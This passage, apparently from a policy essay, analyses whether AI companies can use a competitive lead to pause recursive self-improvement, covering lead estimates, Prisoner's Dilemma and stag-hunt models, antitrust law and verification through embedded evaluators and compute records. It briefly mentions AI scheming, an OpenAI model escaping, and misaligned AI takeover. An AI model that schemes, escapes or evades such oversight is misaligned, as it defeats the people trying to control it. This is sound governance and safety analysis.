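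Under the roadmap, the company uses most of its lead during this pause. People then hand the management of AI development to the AI systems, which need some remaining time to build their successors carefully. Plan C therefore uses the lead to prepare for full recursive self-improvement (RSI), not to avoid it. Unless people keep real authority after the handover, this is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that developers must avoid RSI without human oversight.

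According to the roadmap itself, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". That is much more pessimistic than the 20% in the table.

In the more hopeful slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the leading American company finds evidence that its best model is misaligned while a Chinese rival is only months behind. It stops relying on that model, returns to an older one and develops successors whose written reasoning people can check. The company needs government help as well as its own lead to stay ahead while it does this, and the government gives it rivals' computing power. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the team's later plan would let companies in several countries reach similar capabilities under a verified US–China deal, rather than let one project build an overwhelming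 lead.

### What safety work fits into a few months

During the pause, the company in the roadmap would try to prevent a catastrophe with its current models and make them trustworthy enough to take over from humans. Researchers would look for signs of scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. They would also train models to do better safety research, much of which is hard to check. Other AI systems could help gain more time, for example by designing ways to verify international agreements or by demonstrating dangers to governments.

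A company might get far more done in a few months than it used to, because AI would do much of the work. In the roadmap, the serious safety phase starts roughly when AI triples the effective labour in AI research. If all safety work also went three times as fast, a company that paused for three months could do safety work that would previously have taken nine.

But the roadmap expects human understanding to become the bottleneck, because people have to check that the research is correct. If a third of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs three times as fast, a company would do only about 5.4 months' worth of work in three months. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the company would do no more than nine months' worth in that time.

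A three-month lead is less than Amodei thinks the work needs. In September, he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His target corresponds to Greenblatt's Plan B, in which the US government secures the time, and is much longer than the lead he thinks American companies usually have over one another.

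### How far ahead is anyone?

In the November passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead it can use.

Test scores for the companies' newest models support the lower estimates. In late October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon as the new leader on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (Mowshowitz, *AI #192*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By 19 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on the Epoch index and was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). A company would struggle to plan a three-month pause if its lead might last only weeks.

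The companies also have unreleased models, which could make the real gaps between them larger or smaller than they appear. Anthropic had Mythos for about four months before its general release, so anyone who judged the company by its public models in May would have missed that advantage.

Mythos also allows a rough check of Amodei's estimate of the gap with China. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, which is within Amodei's range. But this comparison covers only one skill, and GLM-5.3 could still be much further behind at AI research.

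danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that American companies' internal models are far ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that the gap is probably widening. He adds that developers outside the frontier lack the enormous computing power needed for RSI. He works for a company that serves open-weight models, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about computing power is sound.

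A rival's cheap model can also make a lead look smaller than it is. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that people alarmed by the low cost of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had missed a long trend of falling costs. If every developer's costs are falling, a cheap model may show only that its maker has kept up with the trend.

Anthropic thinks the United States could extend its lead. Tokenfeed's *Anthropic warns Washington* reports that in one of the company's two scenarios for 2028, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. This is a policy goal, not an estimate of the present gap, and reaching it would require the government to close loopholes in export controls and legislate against the copying of American models.

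### A three-month lead in numbers

Suppose a company is three months (13 weeks) ahead of a rival that never slows down. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up almost half of that lead if the company made no other progress in the meantime. Amodei gives this reason for calling the delay "very substantial" in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

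If the company also finishes four frontier models in a year and waits 14 days before using each one for capabilities research, it loses at most eight more weeks. The two measures together could delay the company by 14 weeks, which is enough for the rival to overtake it.

The waits would probably delay the company by less than that, because researchers can keep using older models. If each new model makes research 20% faster, four waits delay the company by about nine days, leaving it with a lead of five to six weeks at the end of the year. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is four weeks and the remaining lead is three. If only one company adopted Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 days, it could lose its whole lead during the second wait.

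How long a company's lead lasts depends on how fast its rival will move, which the leader can only guess. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice the earlier pace, so it now makes as much progress in three months as it previously would have in six. A rival at the same doubled pace would need three months to close that gap. A rival still at the old pace would need six months, and one at four times the old pace would need only six weeks.

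### How a lead can disappear

Thieves could erase a lead much faster than a rival's researchers could. A company with stolen weights can run the leader's model as soon as it has enough chips, without repeating the training. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of a superhuman AI researcher would leave American companies with no lead to use for safety work. He concludes that they shouldn't build more capable models until they can withstand attacks by foreign states.

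His evidence that they can't yet do so is reasonably good. In July 2026, the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's internal code. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* that testers later got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through weaknesses in other companies' software. Neither break-in shows that the intruders could have taken model weights, which companies may guard more closely. But well-funded state hackers would have far more time and skill than a startup.

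With its six-week delay, Anthropic is giving up part of its lead to protect the rest. According to Constantin, the company searched its internal systems for security flaws and found more than 18,000, all of which have since been repaired. That work is useful, but an attacker might also have found many of those flaws.

Poor security can weaken the argument that American companies must hurry to avoid losing ground to China. The ai2040 roadmap considers a world in which Chinese progress depends mostly on leaked American models and algorithms. If American companies slow down in that world, there is less to steal and China slows down too, so they lose almost no ground. This would not hold if Chinese developers were making most of their progress themselves.

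Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can protect its lead by keeping its best models for internal use, where rivals can't collect their answers, but the public then knows less about them.

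Copying also creates a conflict between two arguments for a lead. The race to the top works when rivals quickly adopt what the leader does, but quick adoption also shortens the lead. A company can try to publish its safety methods and keep its capability methods secret, but many discoveries serve both purposes. For example, a better way to find faults in a training run makes the run both safer and more productive.

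A company may also be wrong about whether it leads. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon before outsiders could use it, and no company can see the models its competitors have not released. A company could overestimate its lead, pause for three months, and find that a rival has overtaken it, or it could keep going because it doesn't realize its lead is long enough to allow a pause.

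## Does competing for the lead undermine the commitment to stop?

A company's lead makes people safer only when the company uses it to slow down or stop while its rivals catch up. Doing so hurts the company, because customers and researchers tend to follow the best model and politicians listen less to a company that has fallen behind. Even CA23, a severe critic of Anthropic, counts commercial success as "extremely useful for policy influence". In an October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei said the forces behind his race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. These reasons for getting ahead still apply once a company is ahead, so when it reaches its threshold, they are also reasons to keep going.

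Rivals make it harder to keep a commitment to pause that depends on having a lead. If three companies are each willing to pause only once they are six months ahead, at most one can be in that position at a time, and the other two are working to close the gap. Even if all three are sincere, they may never pause.

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September over a similar concern. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

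### A game for two players

Whether a company should hold back depends partly on what its rival will do. Conitzer analyses the choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the player that does it and nothing to the other. Each RSI process also causes expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally, whoever started it. If the damage from two processes adds up, one player's payoffs are:

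| | The rival starts RSI | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start RSI | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

When r = 0.75, a company whose rival starts gets −0.5 by starting too and −0.75 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the company gets 0.25 by starting and 0 by holding back. Starting is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so both companies start and get −0.5, although both would have got 0 by holding back. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a bare promise to stop is worth little because each company gains by breaking it, whatever the other does.

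The dilemma exists only when r is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.25, both companies start and are better off for it. At 1.5, starting hurts a company more than it helps, even if the rival has already started, so both hold back out of self-interest.

That is a problem for anyone who calls the race a Prisoner's Dilemma and also expects RSI to be catastrophic. Conitzer heard the comparison at the FAR.AI event in October, and he thinks most people there would have put r far above 1.5. At that level, self-interest should be enough to make the companies stop. If they continue anyway, either they think the danger is much smaller or the game has a different structure.

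Conitzer's second version changes what the players are uncertain about, which changes the structure of the game. RSI is either disastrous no matter who does it or harmless no matter who does it, and nobody knows which. A second attempt then adds no risk, so the expected damage is r whether one company starts or both do. At r = 1.5, a company whose rival has started gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by holding back, because holding back gives up the benefits without reducing the danger. If the rival holds back, the company gets −0.5 by starting and 0 by holding back too.

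Each player should now do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch the stag only if they all keep to the plan. Conitzer prefers a story about two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but abstaining won't save the house if the other is going to light candles anyway. He thinks people could end up in this absurd position only gradually, by getting used to small candles and carrying on when the shops sell only huge ones. AI companies have similarly become used to everyone pushing ahead.

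The truth probably lies between the two versions, in Conitzer's view. The same payoffs cover a middle case, in which a second RSI process adds half as much damage as the first:

| r | Damage adds up fully | Second process adds half | Second process adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and gain |
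| 1.5 | Both hold back | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| 3 | Both hold back | Both hold back | Stag hunt |

A promise to stop works much better in a stag hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a company that trusts its rival's promise has no reason to break its own. How much trust it needs depends on r. If a second process adds nothing, a company should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival starting is below one in three at r = 1.5, two in three at r = 3, or nine in ten at r = 10. The more dangerous a company thinks RSI is, the less reassurance about its rivals it should need.

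Anthropic promises to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and otherwise leaves itself free to continue. In a stag hunt, such a high standard of evidence suits a company that thinks the expected damage is only slightly greater than the benefit, but not one that thinks the damage would be many times greater.

When companies disagree about safety, one optimist can be enough to start the race. Suppose a second process adds no further risk, and one company believes that r is 0.75 while the other believes that it is 1.5. The first starts regardless. The second would have preferred that nobody start, but once the first has, it loses less by joining than by staying out. Competition also favours optimists, since people who think RSI is too dangerous are less likely to build it.

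The model also leaves out the extra loss from being left behind alone. Suppose that a company that holds back while its rival starts loses a further 1, equal to the value of RSI to it. At r = 1.5, with damage that adds up, the company now loses 2 if it follows the rival and 2.5 if it holds back. A game in which both players had a firm reason to hold back becomes a stag hunt, purely because each fears being left behind.

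Real companies can watch each other and respond over months, unlike players who press a button. Conitzer points out that they could make the choice more clear-cut by defining a red line. This is another reason for measurable thresholds, because a company can't match its rival's restraint if it can't tell whether the rival has started. He also doubts that anyone can supply a value for r, since people don't yet understand what would happen if RSI took off.

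### The charge that Anthropic warns and races

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet "races to build ...". They also accuse it of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the CAIS newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

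*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS accused Anthropic on three counts. CAIS said that Anthropic warns about RSI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic can warn about RSI and race towards it without contradicting itself, because it competes in the belief that a careful company should be in front. Its pitch to investors is harder to reconcile with that strategy. Someone who buys shares because of an advantage in RSI is paying for the company to use it, and Anthropic would have to disappoint that person in order to stop. Anthropic did tell investors about risks as well as benefits, warning that it might lose sight of some of its own processes.

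A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress lends some support to the lobbying charge. Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. On 30 November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. This position is considerably better than the draft as Calvin described it, though it came after weeks of criticism.

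The signatories are unusually varied. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said they were united by alarm at a company that equates its own dominance with "the greater good". But they disagree too much to give Anthropic joint advice. Soares and Verdon would want opposite things from it, and the text they signed neither asks for a pause nor claims that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, which are in the same race. According to CA23, Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. The signatories singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

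Soares, writing as So8res (2026), makes a more precise criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so must do "everything in your power" to change the circumstances that force the choice. He thinks Amodei fell short of this in September. When a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill everyone, he talked about Coxon, insisting that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately.

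Soares published his essay on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, the 14-day wait and a set of proposed laws. Those measures partly answer Soares because they are an attempt to change the circumstances. By Soares's standard, however, the company would have to put as much energy into that attempt as it puts into building better models.

Calvin's October list of those efforts included, besides the weaker policy and the draft bill, a team designing custom chips, $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. That is probably true, but it helps the critics, because it shows that Anthropic treats as routine the activity it wants to limit, which is spending heavily on computing power so that AI can accelerate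 AI research.

### Suspicions of self-interest

After Amodei called for slowing down in September and Altman agreed, David Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. Sacks was the White House's AI czar until March and now leads the president's panel of science advisers. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he objected to what the companies wanted in return. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability.

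Sacks is right that a company can slow down without anyone's permission, as both companies later did. His advice is less useful for a longer stop. A company that stops alone does not protect anyone from a rival's RSI. If the two companies agree to stop together, they are competitors agreeing to restrict what they make, which is why they raised antitrust law.

Liability would encourage companies to prevent harms they could afford to pay for. It works poorly for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, or after which nobody is left to sue. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. Sacks suspects him of seeking protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting regulation, but Amodei writes that obeying the new rules shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient on its own.

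President Trump went further than Sacks. According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, Trump dismissed pacing as a gift to China and then called it a "sick conspiracy". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain. Some people who want more regulation are also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

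This worry is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. If the public comes to believe that only a few companies can handle AI safely, those companies no longer face smaller competitors. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, called a "handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" a risk in itself. Mistral has a commercial interest in this complaint, though the complaint may still be valid.

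Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that warnings about AI risk predate the AI companies. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worried about an arms race and hoped developers could cooperate. Many people with no company to promote share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

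Alexander also cites people who gave up money or position. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

This evidence is more than enough to dismiss the idea that companies invented the danger to raise their share price. But it doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a sincere person can still write rules that suit his own company. In one of Alexander's own examples, Amodei hired a policy adviser in 2017 named Page Hedley, who told OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert a catastrophic race. Hedley remembers Greg Brockman repeatedly asking how they would raise more money, and "How do we win?"

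### Can companies police themselves?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes but objects to trusting the industry to supervise itself. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's work, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose draconian fines.

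Evaluators' pay is another weakness. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees working beside them will eventually apply to join them, but that the money to match those salaries has to come from people deeply invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

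METR's work at Anthropic this autumn fits parts of this account. One of the evaluators had discussed a job there, and Anthropic could refuse their requests. But METR published a conclusion less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public report, which a captured auditor would have been unlikely to do. The evaluators reached their conclusions reasonably independently, though they depended much more on Anthropic for what they could see.

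Karpf wrote in September, when the evaluators were a voluntary commitment. By 30 November Amodei had included them in his principles for legislation, which would supply the government enforcement that Karpf considers essential. Karpf would still object that Amodei favours rules Anthropic already follows because they require no change from it and burden its rivals. Legislators therefore have good reason to look for requirements that Anthropic would find inconvenient, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can still be worth having.

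### Racing in two directions

Anthropic pulls its rivals towards both better standards and superintelligence. Mowshowitz calls that a bad trade, and whether he is right depends on how good the standards are. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this view the operational excellence theory of alignment, meaning that competent work and moderate caution will be enough.

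If the theory is true, every rival that copies Anthropic becomes much safer, and arriving somewhat sooner is an acceptable tradeoff. If alignment instead requires discoveries that nobody has made, better standards would prevent many ordinary accidents but leave the main danger in place, and there would be less time to make those discoveries. Amodei's evidence that the race to the top works, from recruiting and from rivals' imitation, is about whether practices spread, not whether they are good enough. Mowshowitz also slightly doubts the recruiting evidence, since applicants may praise whatever practice they expect Anthropic to like.

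In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only for as long as that lead lasts can't be enough.

The common objection to pausing is that it gives the lead to less careful companies or to China. Lifland partly accepts this. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei, as Mowshowitz summarises him, thinks the United States has other ways of restraining China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Both agree that fear of China doesn't justify going at full speed,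 but they disagree about how much time safety needs.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against companies stopping alone. It criticises SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for having no plan for what happens if the race continues. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest company that doesn't will allow.

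A joint pause would ease much of the conflict between competing for the lead and stopping, because companies that stop together keep their relative positions. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are closer to one another than to Chinese developers, they could stop together for longer than any of them could alone. But the length of the pause would depend on the most advanced company that refused to join, and each participant would have to trust the others not to continue in secret.

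### What the companies' conduct shows

An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to take it than an insincere one. Most of what the companies have done fits either description:

| Action | If the company is sincere | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to halt | It now thinks that stopping alone would help careless rivals, and says so before the promise falls due | It sees that the promise may soon apply and removes it |
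| Anthropic holds back Mythos for four months | It gives cyber defenders time at its own expense | It avoids blame for attacks and can still use the model internally |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | It wants better security and alignment before it goes on | It chooses a delay long enough to earn praise and short enough to keep its place |
| OpenAI pauses training after a model escapes | It accepts a competitive cost to find out what went wrong | It has to repair its security anyway and fears regulators |
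| Anthropic's leaders call for restraint around a share sale | The danger has become urgent as the models have improved | They want to impress investors and influence the rules |
| OpenAI promises in its 2018 charter to help a safer project that is ahead | It wants to prevent a race at the end | It earns goodwill from a promise that only it can trigger |

Dropping the promise counts against Anthropic even on the generous reading. The company gave it up before the conflict it feared had arisen, and the replacement allows it to continue in a close race, which is when a promise to stop matters most. Amodei told Calvin that the company needed the flexibility. Perhaps it did, but outsiders then have to rely on the judgement of whoever runs Anthropic at the time, which gives them less assurance than a rule would, even if that person is sincere.

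Delays that cost a developer money are better evidence of its willingness to stop. Amodei's reply to Calvin listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, including the Mythos delay, strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. He acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

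Unlike the three decisions, the pretraining delay required Anthropic to slow its own research, which makes it more informative about RSI than anything else on the list. Amodei's explanation, which StanislavKrym quotes, was that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". A company interested only in its image would have had little reason to admit that its standard had been too low.

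The timing of the announcement is less flattering. Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest such sale ever, and announced the delay eleven days later. A company might reasonably wait until its plans were final, or it might prefer that investors pay before they hear that the next model will be late. The important questions are when Anthropic decided on the delay and what investors knew by then, but Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided".

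Anthropic's calls for restraint are easier to defend, since Amodei published the first of them two months before the sale and had held similar views for more than a decade. Telling investors that the company might slow down is also an unlikely way to raise its share price. But the warning would do little to lower the price if investors didn't believe it, and buyers who expected Anthropic to stop for a long time would probably not have valued it at $1.5 trillion.

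The sale matters more for its effect on later decisions. Karpf wrote of Amodei in September, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." A pause that cut the share price by a tenth would now cost shareholders $150 billion, and many of the employees whose support it would need own shares. The $81 billion is only about a sixth of the value of the computing deals on Calvin's list. During a pause, Anthropic could use idle chips for safety research or to serve existing customers, but it would still need revenue to pay for them. The company may have been sincere when it signed those deals and still have made its promise harder to keep.

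In its 2018 charter, OpenAI proposed a different approach. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for safety, so it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building it first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

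This is a clever answer to the stag hunt, because the company that is behind joins the leader and the leader no longer has to hurry. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, and a company is least likely to credit a competitor with being careful when that competitor is ahead. The clause also requires one company to be clearly ahead. With their best public models almost level in November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could each decide that the other did not yet qualify for its help.

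## Could the limit be made to bind every developer?

A company's limits on itself don't bind its rivals. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that even if most frontier companies are safe, a single one that isn't could endanger the public, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Anthropic's rules don't cover the work of Google DeepMind, which a day earlier had credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

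No major law or agreement yet limits how fast AI may improve AI. Laws in California and the European Union require companies to assess and disclose risks, while the newer agreements are voluntary.

### From an option to pause to a draft law

On 4 June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It wrote that it "expect[s]" it would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not promise to. Such a pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

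Anthropic answered none of those three questions, and Scientific American said the proposal gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". The offer requires little of Anthropic until somebody builds a verification system, though the company promised research towards one.

In late July, employees of the American frontier companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, more than 1,300 people signed, with every one of these companies represented, and the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support. The letter leaves open whether to use the tools to slow down, which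 probably made it easier to sign. It still shows that many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown want one to be possible.

In September, Amodei offered a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

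Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second is the one that would slow any developer down, and Amodei wrote that parts of it would need government support.

He had already called for binding rules in June. In a passage that Amadori quotes in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, he took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his model. His November essay turned that idea into five principles for legislation:

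1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, keeps a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen it substantially.
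5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would let the government stop a model that is never released outside the company, which no outsider can do under the companies' own policies. Lifland expects disputes over every such decision, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He still supports the power because he trusts the companies even less than the government to weigh their own risks and benefits.

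The fourth principle's waiting period regulates when a company may use a new model, so regulators need not place each task on the spectrum from routine coding help to full RSI. But they would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities". A company that made twenty small improvements, none significant by itself, might never have to wait.

On 8 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill with a similar delay. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the company could train it further, test it, sell it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill would also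 cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to such research, though a company that doubled its total computing power could still double the amount it used for this research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

A federal law would be harder to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any bill Congress passed and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

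### Why the companies can't simply agree

Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and competition law is the main reason. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have fewer new products to choose from, and each company would face less competitive pressure from the other.

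Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court held that the law doesn't let an industry decide for itself that competition is unsafe. European competition law can also apply to agreements that limit technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. AI companies would say they were withholding something dangerous rather than a public benefit, as the carmakers were, but both cases involve rivals who agree to develop a technology more slowly than they could.

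Companies are still allowed to publish their safety methods, lobby together for a law, and each slow down independently. Pachocki's common limits are meant to stay within those bounds, since each laboratory would adopt them individually, as Kaplan describes the plan. But a company in Conitzer's stag hunt holds back only because it trusts its rival to do the same. For a joint pause to work, companies would have to give each other assurances, which a prosecutor would use to prove an agreement.

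A law requiring every company to wait would remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. A narrow exemption would be wise. It might cover waiting periods and training limits but not prices or customers, and require a regulator to approve and publish each agreement.

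### What inspectors would have to detect

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about a dangerous technology. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. But Anthropic accepts that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that the company still understated how hard the technology would be to control.

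An inspector who counted data centers would learn almost nothing about what was running inside them. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% of its peak. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days. That is a large installation, but the leading companies have many times as much computing power, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than 10^26 operations.

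A compute record would help more. It would log which chips ran which jobs, for how long and for whom. When a company rents chips, the cloud provider has a second copy, so an inspector could compare the two. The record would reveal a large training run on registered chips, but it would miss any work done on unregistered ones. It would reveal much less about how a company uses its models internally, because a model writing training code for its successor can look the same in the record as one writing code for a customer.

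Outsiders can learn even less from a published loss curve. It covers only pretraining, so it can't show whether researchers used the model during a waiting period.

Checking that a company has observed a waiting period requires access to its internal records. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and must keep it out of capabilities research for 60 days, until 30 April. An embedded evaluator could confirm when the weights last changed, obtain the logs of every internal request to the model, and read a sample. If 1% of the requests broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If 0.1% did, the chance would fall to 26%. These odds assume that the logs are complete and that the evaluator can tell safety work from capabilities work, which even the company's own engineers may find difficult.

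| What a rule must detect | Embedded evaluator | Compute record | Published loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Runs in the systems the evaluator can see | Large runs on registered chips | The result, if the company reports the model |
| Use of a new model for research | Yes, from logs and samples of the work | That the model is running, but not why | No |
| Share of research done by AI | An estimate from logs, interviews and tests | Computing power that AI agents use | No |

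The last row is the hardest to turn into a rule. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of any automation measure would indicate too much risk, and point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has attached a limit to the figures it publishes. Their proposed comprehension audits would impose consequences without needing such a limit. If the people responsible for a piece of research couldn't explain it without AI, they would have to stop developing it, and hold any release that depends on it, until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would have its authority to release suspended and would have to withdraw affected releases. The audit tests whether people have kept control of the work, rather than how much of it AI does. An embedded evaluator is well placed to carry it out.

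### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

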